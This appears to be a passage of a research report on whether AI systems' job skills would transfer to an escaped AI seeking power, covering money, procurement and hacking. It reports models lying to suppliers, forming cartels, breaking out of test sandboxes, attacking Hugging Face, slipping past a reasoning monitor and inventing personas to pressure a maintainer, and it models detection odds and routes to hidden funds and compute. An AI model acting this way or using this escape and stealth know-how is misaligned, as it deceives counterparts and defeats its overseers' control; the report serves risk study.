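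Private trading strategies could be doing better. Business Standard reports that Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that anyone whose AI traders start working will keep quiet about it. Competition would also matter less to an unreleased model that was well ahead of everyone else's, because it could profit from mistakes that other traders' models missed, at least until they caught up.

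### Raising money from donors and investors

AI can already persuade people to give small sums, as the experiment with charity donations showed. Investors put in far more money and expect some control in return. They can replace a founder who performs badly, sue one who lies, and warn other investors. An AI has no assets for a court to seize and no career to protect. That is investors' main reason for refusing to fund one, and a better pitch wouldn't change it.

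In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey had created and made famous on social media. Andreessen got no shares or promise of repayment. The novelty that attracted him would wear off if thousands of chatbots asked for money.

Investors have funded companies that build AI founders. Feltsense (2026) announced in February that it had raised $5.1 million to build agents that come up with products, make them and find customers without human help. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Feltsense* that the company plans to keep ownership of the businesses its agents create, though those businesses could also raise outside money. Investors could then hold a human-run company responsible, and the AI would own nothing.

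Raising money doesn't always require accountability, since plenty of people have bought cryptocurrency tokens from anonymous issuers. An AI might raise money that way without anyone asking who it was. But the buyers are mostly betting that the price will rise, and a new token has to compete with thousands of others for their attention.

### Companies run by AI

Starting a company takes less capital than trading and doesn't always require investors. Noqta reports that Polsia, a platform for companies run by AI, has raised $30 million. When the entrepreneur Andreas Klinger gave Polsia his credit card and asked it to surprise him, it researched him, proposed a business, set up the infrastructure and tweeted about the idea before the business had a web page. This shows how quickly an AI can start a company, but not whether the company will find customers. The business also had a human to pay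 its bills, because Klinger had provided his card.

The startup General Intelligence was trying to build what its founder, Andrew Pignanelli, called the first fully autonomous company. He thought it could appear in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *From One-Person Companies to Generative Media, AI Funding Spans the Stack*. The same article says coordination and memory were still missing, since AI couldn't yet maintain a lasting understanding of how a business works. Shops run by AI test that ability more directly, because the AI has to keep track of stock and suppliers.

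An AI could more easily sell the work that task-share measures count. Claude Fable 5.2 can already complete many freelance projects to a professional standard, and a freelancer needs no factory or investors. But a client who knows that an AI is doing the work can usually hire the same model, or one nearly as good, directly from a developer. The AI could charge much more than the developer only if clients thought they were hiring a person, or if it had found customers that others had missed.

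### Who can legally own the money

No country treats an AI as a legal person that can own property. An AI trying to run an ordinary US business would meet this problem at four steps:

1. Incorporating. A company needs a person or another organization to set it up, and Delaware, the most popular state for large companies, requires corporate directors to be human. A human nominee, meaning someone who lends their name, solves this. Cryptocurrency doesn't, though an AI that only wants to hold coins may not need a company.
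2. Opening a bank account. Banks must check a customer's identity. For a company, they generally have to identify its main owners and at least one person who controls it. A nominee can supply the documents. Cryptocurrency removes this step, because anyone who has a wallet's private key can move the coins in it.
3. Signing contracts. Software can already make binding agreements, as online shops do all day, but they bind the person or company using the software. With a nominee, the contract binds the nominee or the company. Some cryptocurrency programs carry out a deal automatically, which works for swapping coins but can't make a supplier repair a broken server.
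4. Paying tax. The tax authority expects a return from a person or organization, and a company applying for a tax number has to name a human who is responsible for it. A nominee can file the return. Paying in cryptocurrency doesn't remove the tax, though it may make the income harder to trace.

The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to avoid needing a permanent nominee. Someone could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that makes the company follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other lawyers dispute that US state laws allow this, and the company's bank would still want the name of a person in control.

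A nominee therefore removes all four obstacles on paper but creates a new one, because the nominee legally controls the money. They could empty the account, and the AI couldn't sue them. They might also commit a crime if they lied to the bank about who was in charge. An AI with a willing and loyal nominee could accomplish a lot, but finding that person takes the skills of someone who recruits human sources.

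### Theft

Stealing money doesn't require customers, investors or a legal name. No job description includes theft, so task-share measures don't count it, although penetration testers have much of the hacking skill needed.

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, probably the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). At its current size and average return, Bridgewater's AI fund would take more than ten years to make as much.

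Binance at first suspected that the thieves had used an engineer's compromised laptop to submit unauthorized withdrawals. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that Binance had no evidence that they had obtained the private keys to its wallets. A later investigation, which Futurism covered in November, found that the thieves had spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The theft combined hacking with the kind of deception that case officers practice.

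The thieves found it harder to keep the money than to take it. Within a day, companies including Tether and Circle, which issue cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, helped freeze close to $3 billion. The FBI published 628 addresses linked to the theft and urged companies to block transactions involving them. The thieves still had about $3.3 billion in unfrozen funds.

By early October 2025, the analytics firm Elliptic had linked more than $2 billion of that year's stolen cryptocurrency to North Korea. Of that, $1.5 billion came from a single exchange, Bybit, and the rest came from more than thirty other hacks averaging about $17 million each. North Korea's hackers have a government to shelter them, while an escaped AI would depend on computers that their owners could switch off. A theft as large as Bybit's would alert everyone the AI was hiding from, but smaller thefts attract less attention.

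### What an income buys in computing power

For an escaped AI, the most important regular expense might be the chips it runs on. The number it can rent depends on its monthly income, I, and the hourly price of a chip, p. A month has about 730 hours:

number of chips = I ÷ (730 × p)

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November rental prices for Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. The mid-October price for the older H100 comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

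| Chip | Price per hour | Chips for $100,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 | About 50 |
| B200 | $9.52 | About 14 |
| B300 | $10.85 | About 13 |

Prices vary a good deal between sellers. The cloud company Nebius began charging $4.50 an hour for an H100 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, the same income is enough to rent only 30 H100s.

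A common type of server has eight chips, which is enough to run very large open-weight models. Renting one with B200s would cost about $55,600 a month, so $100,000 would pay for one and most of a second. Developers don't publish the size of the leading closed models, which might need more than eight chips. The average US salary, about $5,800 a month, wouldn't cover the rent for even one B200.

But one server can run many copies of a model at once. A copy working around the clock at $60 an hour, the rate a human penetration tester earns, would bring in $43,800 a month, so two copies would more than cover the cost of the server. At $18 an hour, the cost of the cheaper ARTEMIS system in 2025, five copies would be needed. Finding that much steady work under a false name would probably be harder than doing the work.

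Rising prices also reduce what an income can buy. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that B200 rents had risen 120% since January 2026, so the same money rented fewer than half as many chips. This would matter less to a thief, because a single theft of $17 million would pay for the eight-chip server for about 25 years at November's price, if the thief could find someone to accept the money.

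## Logistics, procurement and operations management

Money is of little use to an AI that can't turn it into goods, deliveries and work. In a firm, buyers find suppliers and negotiate prices, logisticians schedule deliveries and decide how much stock to keep, and operations managers direct the workers. An AI seeking power would need all of these skills, because it has no body and can get physical things done only by ordering goods and services, hiring people or controlling machines.

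GDPval includes some of these jobs but not the bargaining they involve, and no single document can show whether an AI could keep a business stocked for months. Trials test both abilities by having an AI run a shop.

### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, reordered and answered customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius, so this first phase didn't test bargaining with real suppliers.

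Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius was good at finding sellers of unusual products but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to the discounts, then brought them back within days.

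*Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) describes seven real vending machines run by AI. They had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly helped.

By December 2025, Claudius had newer models, better software and machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and it rarely had a loss-making week, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). Two mundane changes helped considerably. Claudius now always had access to the price it had paid for each item, and had to look up prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer.

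Adding an AI chief executive helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

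People spoke up to correct these mistakes, and Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase. The improved results therefore came from an AI whose spending a human checked, and an AI working secretly would lose that check. Breaking onion law might not matter to it, but being talked out of its stock would. Wall Street Journal reporters testing a machine got it to give away everything it had, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

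### A shop and a café

Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI manager called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

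Luna got the shop ready by opening day but failed to schedule any staff for that day, SFist (2026) reports. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few people for busy weekends, which it changed after talking to the team. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of a Bloomberg article summarized in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. If that figure refers to sales, rent alone would take half of it. By August, Luna's $100,000 was down to $61,186, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), which cites TIME.

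These losses are weaker evidence than they look, because many new boutiques lose money in their first months, the founders never expected this one to be lucrative, and nobody ran a similar shop under a human manager for comparison. Luna's handling of its staff is more informative. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a lateness policy, but the policy dropped out of its memory, and for weeks it answered every late arrival with "no worries". The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna dismissed the employee only after Andon Labs reminded it. Another employee told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had.

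Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI called Mona. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

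Mona had only descriptions of the kitchen, which a human manager would have seen in person. It therefore depended on its workers for facts as well as labor, and workers who disliked the AI could have let it keep buying eggs.

### A simulated year in business

The shops are slow and expensive to run, so Andon Labs also has a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model gets $500 to set up a vending machine business and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

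The table gives results as of September 24, 2026, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the conduct comes from a competitive version of the benchmark, in which several models run vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't been charged for |
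| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected cartels |

Every model in the table turned $500 into at least $9,000, so staying organized for a simulated year is no longer the problem it was. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result. Most human shopkeepers might fall well short of that too. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that pace the leading model would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, but linear extrapolation is unreliable here, since one company's models went from $35 to $10,537 within a few releases.

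Claude Fable 5.2, which did well on freelance projects, ranked 12th at running a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, it recognized the simulation and remembered details from the paper about it. It thought a supplier's closure was a trap and a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its score may therefore understate how well it would manage a real business, since a model that thinks its suppliers are fictional has less reason to haggle with them.

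### Bargaining with suppliers

Models have invented better offers to get lower prices from suppliers, which is an old tactic in purchasing. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, it took the prices it had paid, lowered them by about 21%, and presented the results as what a previous distributor had charged for months. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

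Such tricks might work less well outside the simulation, where a wholesaler can ask to see an invoice and sales representatives talk to one another. The tricks also don't seem necessary, because the model that made the most money told no lies. Andon Labs says the best models tend to get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers, and an honest buyer can do both.

When assessing the risk of a takeover, the lies are better evidence of the models' inclinations than of their skill. The models were told that only their bank balance counted, and several cheated the people they dealt with, though nobody told them to. An employer who looked only at the balance would think the model was a good buyer and miss the cheating.

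### Hiring people and controlling machines

An AI can already hire people through ordinary services and doesn't need a special one. Luna used Yelp to find painters and contractors for the shop, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. When the Stockholm café needed a barista, its AI manager posted job listings, read résumés, held interviews by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026).

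Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. One apologized for not being able to see the interviewer's face because the camera was off, and Luna replied that it had no face. Some people will clearly take instructions and a job from an AI, but Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. Giving up another job to work for an AI with no company behind it is a much bigger risk than doing a day's painting for a stranger's credit card, and these trials don't show how many people would take it.

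Robots would free an AI from this problem, but they still handle objects much worse than people do. In a November 2026 test by Artificial Analysis, nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot. All nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) also describes an experiment with real robotic arms. With improved control software, GPT-6.2 Astra stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes and an average cost of $12.72 in AI processing. Attempts with the original software took 16.6 minutes, cost $164.34 and failed half the time.

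A person could do that job in seconds. The improvement came without a better model, so costs could fall quickly. For now, though, it would usually be cheaper for an AI to pay someone to do physical work.

### Ordinary goods, controlled goods and production

Buying ordinary goods is the easiest of these tasks for an AI, and it attracts little attention. On Douyin, a Chinese video and shopping platform, about 5% of purchases in October 2026 came through chatbot links, according to The Straits Times' *China's Singles Day shopping festival puts AI selling power to the test*. Agents on Chinese platforms can also pay, apply coupons and schedule delivery. A seller has no reason to be suspicious when an AI orders computers, vans or laboratory glassware, if the payment goes through and someone signs for the delivery.

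Controlled goods are different because the seller has to check who is buying. In the United States, for example, a buyer of explosives needs a federal license or permit, and a business that handles controlled drugs has to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration. A seller who skips the checks risks prosecution, so persuasion and a good offer don't help a buyer much. Screening of DNA orders is based on the same idea. None of the AI-run shops has tested such checks. Andon Labs itself obtained the permits for its San Francisco shop, and Luna's stock consists of goods such as candles and board games.

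An AI that manages purchasing for a licensed mining firm can order explosives every week under the firm's license. Suppliers check the firm's paperwork but not the buyer's motives. The remaining obstacles to diverting explosives are the records the firm must keep and the people at the site who would notice a missing delivery. Automating a buyer's job in a licensed industry could therefore give an AI access that even a very skilled outsider would struggle to get.

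Running production is harder than either kind of buying. A shop sells finished goods, and if the candles don't arrive it can sell tote bags. A factory needs the right part at the right machine, and one missing valve can stop every later step. Someone also has to maintain the machines, judge quality and know what the equipment can do. The café came closest to production of any of these trials, and Mona's mistake with the eggs was a failure to know what the equipment could do. It did little harm because the baristas understood the kitchen. A factory's workers would catch many similar mistakes, so the AI would depend on their knowledge and goodwill to run the factory.

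### A manager with thousands of workers

If an AI became good enough to run deliveries for a large firm, directing 5,000 workers and their vehicles, the competence premise would hold directly, because the job consists of making people and goods move. The AI would send its orders straight to the drivers, whereas a military planner needs a general to sign the plan.

The AI could also misuse some of that reach without anyone noticing at first. For example, it could send a load of computers to a warehouse it had rented in the firm's name. A driver who gets an unfamiliar address usually just goes there, and each driver sees only a few of the day's trips. Getting drivers to block a highway would be much harder, since they would ask why. Invoices and stock counts would eventually reveal the missing computers, unless the AI kept those records too and nobody checked them against the shelves.

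This control lasts only as long as workers follow the AI's instructions and the firm pays them. At the average US wage, 5,000 workers cost about $6.7 million a week. If the firm cut the AI off, the AI might try to keep paying them with stolen money. A theft of $17 million, typical of North Korea's smaller hacks in 2025, would cover two and a half weeks of wages. The firm would still own the trucks, fuel and depots, and most workers would presumably stop as soon as their real employer told them to.

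The firm might hesitate to switch off the AI. If it no longer employs anyone who can plan the routes, its deliveries would stop, and managers who only suspect a problem may prefer to wait for proof. A firm can reduce this pressure by keeping some human dispatchers who regularly plan routes, or by having another developer's model ready to take over. Both cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so a firm that automated the job to save on wages has a reason to avoid them.

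## Whether skill used with permission carries over to use without it

A locksmith opens doors for people who have lost their keys. If the owner objected, the lock and the locksmith's skill would be the same, but the job would be much harder. Nobody would switch off the alarm or mention the back door. A neighbor who saw a stranger crouching at the lock might call the police. The locksmith couldn't drill for an hour or fetch another tool from the van and try again, and couldn't ask a colleague for advice without explaining what it was for.

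The transfer premise is that an AI's skills would still work without permission. Whether they would depends on more than skill, because a position also supplies five other things:

- access: entry to the buildings, computer systems and meetings where the work happens
- information: what the employer or client knows and passes on
- legal standing: the right to act, sign, own and buy, which other people may check before they cooperate
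- room for error: the chance to fail or attract attention and then try again
- helpers: people who do part of the work or catch mistakes

An AI acting on its own would have to get these some other way or manage without them. The table gives rough judgments of how much each job family depends on them. "High" means the work would go much worse without that thing.

| Job family | Access | Information | Legal standing | Room for error | Helpers |
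|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Biological research | High | Low | High | High | High |
| Lobbying, public relations and political consulting | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Intelligence analysis and handling human sources | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Military staff planning | High | High | High | High | High |
| Trading, fundraising and starting companies | Low | Low | High | Medium | Low |
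| Logistics, procurement and operations management | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |

Staff planning gets a high rating throughout because a plan has no effect until a commander approves it and units carry it out. Penetration testing depends least on position, apart from room for error. Its rating for legal standing is low because the same techniques work on a computer with or without a contract, although using them without permission is a crime. A supplier of explosives, by contrast, asks for a license before handing anything over. Lacking legal standing therefore prevents some kinds of work but only leads to punishment for others. Punishment may also matter less to an AI than to a person, unless it includes switching off the AI's computers.

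### Jobs that already meet resistance

Some workers routinely face opponents. In some penetration tests, managers don't warn their own security staff, who try to catch the tester as they would a criminal. Traders deal with people who want the better side of the bargain, and campaign consultants work against other consultants. An AI that succeeded under these conditions would have shown that it can work against resistance as well as with a cooperative client. The resistance is limited, though, since a rival campaign can answer an advertisement but can't cut off the other side's electricity.

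Another argument for transfer is that an action can be the same with or without permission. For example, a command that takes over a server works whether or not the owner has authorized it.

Suppose a burglar tells the locksmith that he owns the house. The locksmith opens the door as skillfully as ever because he thinks it is an ordinary job. In 2025, hackers deceived an AI in much the same way.

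### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

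Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours, then a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Humans picked the targets and decided when to move from looking to attacking, whether Claude could use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. Most of the tools were standard open-source programs for penetration testing, so the work was nearly the same as a penetration tester's, except that the targets hadn't agreed to it.

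This is direct evidence that skill used with permission carries over to use without it. The victims had given Claude no access, information or permission, and some of the attacks still worked. But the operators gave Claude helpers and room for error. Claude also often overstated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the humans had to check everything. If "a handful" means five, the attacks succeeded against about one target in six, and there is no figure for how many a human team would have broken into.

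The campaign also went on for so long that it triggered detection, according to Anthropic, which ended it by banning the accounts over the following ten days. An AI running on its own computers would have no supplier reading its requests, so it couldn't be caught that way.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

Humans intended the harm in the espionage campaign, but in 2026, models broke into real systems during safety tests even though nobody had told them to attack those systems.

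| Test | Models | Outcome | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed; got into a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took user data from a real company and apparently deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Broke into one outside organization | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
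| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside organization's machine | The budget ran out |
| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI shut down the tests |
| OpenAI | Internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |

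Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google confirmed a similar case, which The Indian Express covered in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September).

In Anthropic's four cases, Claude was told that it had no internet access and that the exercise was a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the test and the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had arguably been reasonable to think the targets were fake.

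In September Anthropic revised that judgment, because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. In all four cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

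Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When researchers paused its transcript and asked, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said it was authorized to be there. It didn't know that it lacked the owner's permission. These cases show that the skill works when the owner hasn't agreed, but they are much weaker evidence of how a model would perform if it knew it was an intruder and had to act like one.

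The targets in the three cases that Anthropic first reported were also easy. Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. The two organizations it had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. An attacker needs little skill to stay hidden from victims who aren't looking, and there are presumably many of them.

Mythos 5's session also gives an idea of how much extra work it takes to act without an employee's position. To publish its package, it needed an account, which required an email address. A new employee gets one on the first morning, but the email services Mythos 5 tried first required a phone number. It had no phone and no money to pay for a number, and its attempts to find money failed. It eventually found an email service that the package registry accepted. About 1,300 of its 1,881 actions came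 between the decision to publish and the first publication.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident is stronger evidence than the others that skill used with permission carries over to use without it. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models were supposed to be working separately, without internet access, on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. Without human direction, they found a way out through an internal software service and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mostly to look for answers or ways to pass the test.

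The agents obtained much of what a job would have given them. They gained access by exploiting previously unknown flaws, found information on the public internet, including other people's passwords, and recruited helpers from among themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments shared an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

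The agents' activity crashed the internal service on July 4, and OpenAI's staff removed their credentials and rebuilt the service. On July 8, the day the rebuilt service was ready, agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.

OpenAI wasn't trying to catch the agents, though. The security leaders who handled the outage didn't know that the message board existed or understand what the agents were using it for. Other staff had noticed parts of the activity much earlier. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and on June 27 an alert led responders to the test itself. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. An outside intruder doing the same things would probably have lost its access that day. The agents kept theirs because they were OpenAI's own models doing an approved test, which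 gave them more room for error than any stolen access would have.

That weakens the incident as evidence about an AI attacking from outside, but it is much more relevant to a model inside its developer's own systems, where self-exfiltration would start. By July 19 the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

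### When someone notices

A penetration tester who sets off an alarm explains who they are and carries on, or writes in the report that the alarm works, but an intruder may lose their access to the system, the stolen passwords and the element of surprise. An AI hiding from its developer could lose everything at once, because people who know it has escaped can look for its computers and have them switched off.

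Small risks add up over a long operation. If d is the chance that someone notices on any given day, and the days are independent, then over n days:

chance of staying hidden = (1 − d)ⁿ

If an AI runs a 1% risk of detection each day, its chance of lasting undetected is 74% over 30 days but only 16% over 180 days. If it could cut the daily risk to 0.1%, its chance of lasting 180 days would be 84%. So a modest difference in stealth, which a two-day test would hardly reveal, could determine whether a six-month operation goes undetected.

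None of the 2026 incidents tested this. Each of Anthropic's runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The attack on Hugging Face's production systems lasted from July 11 to July 13 and was conspicuous. The Decoder reported about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. Hugging Face detected the attack, largely with its own AI according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible.

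However, the agents had little reason to be stealthy, so their conspicuous behavior doesn't show that they couldn't have been. They mostly tried to fool the software that scored their test, and Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some learned to make their own transcripts show false results, but the examples were obvious trial runs, and he didn't see any agent alter the original records.

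Mythos 5 got past a monitor, apparently without meaning to. Anthropic later ran the transcript through a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. Like the model, the monitor treated the actions as simulated, because the model had repeatedly stated that everything was. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The closest thing to a contest with an alert human comes from the UK's AISI, which deliberately gave models internet access for a hacking exercise in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless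 and considered starting again under a new identity.

The maintainer still refused the code. AISI's security staff then spotted the agent because it was sending data through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent reacted to resistance much as a human fraudster would, but it failed. AISI thinks the margin was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier. It found no evidence of real-world harm. One failure against one careful volunteer is weak evidence of how often the approach would work, and an AI could try it on thousands of projects.

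All of this evidence concerns hacking and the deception that went with it. For the other job families, any judgment about transfer rests mostly on what the work requires. Trading skill should carry over well once an AI has an account, since orders are filled regardless of who places them. Lobbying skill carries over badly if officials refuse to meet with the AI.

### Inability, refusal and safeguards

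An AI may fail to carry out an attack because it is unable to, because it refuses, or because a safeguard (a separate system that checks requests or actions) blocks it. A test score can record all three as the same failure, but they give very different amounts of protection against a takeover.

Refusal can change completely while ability stays the same. Anthropic replayed the moment when Opus 4.7 found the real company, changing only the evidence in front of it:

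| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted on the company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | About 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A direct note that access was prohibited | 0% |

The model had the same hacking skill in the first and last rows, so seeing only one of them could mislead someone about whether it could attack the company or be stopped from doing so. OpenAI's technical report describes a similar effect with ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

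Newer models are also less inclined to do this. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The drop isn't evidence of a loss of skill. The drop also may not carry over fully to real systems, since the newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

Safeguards can also hide a model's skill. When Hugging Face asked leading models to help analyze the attack, their safeguards blocked the work, so the company used another model, GLM, instead, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The blocked models could very likely have done the analysis. The testers in these incidents had switched off such safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic calculates that the filters on its public models would have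 stopped all three cases it studied in depth.

An escaped model would no longer face those filters, because they run on the developer's computers. It would keep any tendency to refuse that it had learned in training, but a model that had chosen to escape would already have overcome that tendency in one important respect. The espionage campaign showed that a false story can overcome it too. Of filters, refusal and inability, only inability would reliably hold back an AI that was trying to take power, so the transfer premise needs evidence from unfiltered models that are willing to try.

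### A test that would settle it

For hacking, a direct test is possible. An organization would agree to let an AI attack a full copy of its network, with copies of its real defenses and no connection to anything else. In half the runs, the AI would have what a penetration tester has: an account, a description of the network, and a client who ignores the alarms. In the other half it would have none of these, and a security team would know that an intruder was coming and could lock it out. The first time the team removed it, the run would be over. The result would be a simple ratio:

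transfer ratio = success rate without permission ÷ success rate with permission

A ratio near 1 would support the premise, and a ratio near 0 would refute it for that network. Further runs could remove one advantage at a time to see which matters most. Human professionals would need to attempt both versions, since they too would do worse without permission.

Each run should last months. At the $11 an hour that GPT-6.2 Astra cost on AISI's Zero Energy range, running the AI continuously for 90 days would cost about $24,000, far less than the security team. The Astra models' perfect record on that range suggests that the success rate with permission could be close to 100% on some networks. Nobody appears to have published the success rate without permission.

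The AI might guess that it was in a test, as Claude often did, and not bother to hide. The organizers could mostly fix this by telling it that getting caught would mean a score of zero, which would give it a reason to be careful whatever it believed. The results would then show what it could do, but not what it would choose to do.

Jobs that depend on deceiving people are harder to test, because people who know they are in an experiment are on their guard, and those who don't know haven't consented. When companies send their own staff fake phishing emails, managers usually consent on everyone else's behalf. Managers at banks, suppliers and DNA companies could likewise let an AI with no employer behind it apply as a customer, without warning the clerks who run the checks.

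## Whether the separate job skills add up to a takeover

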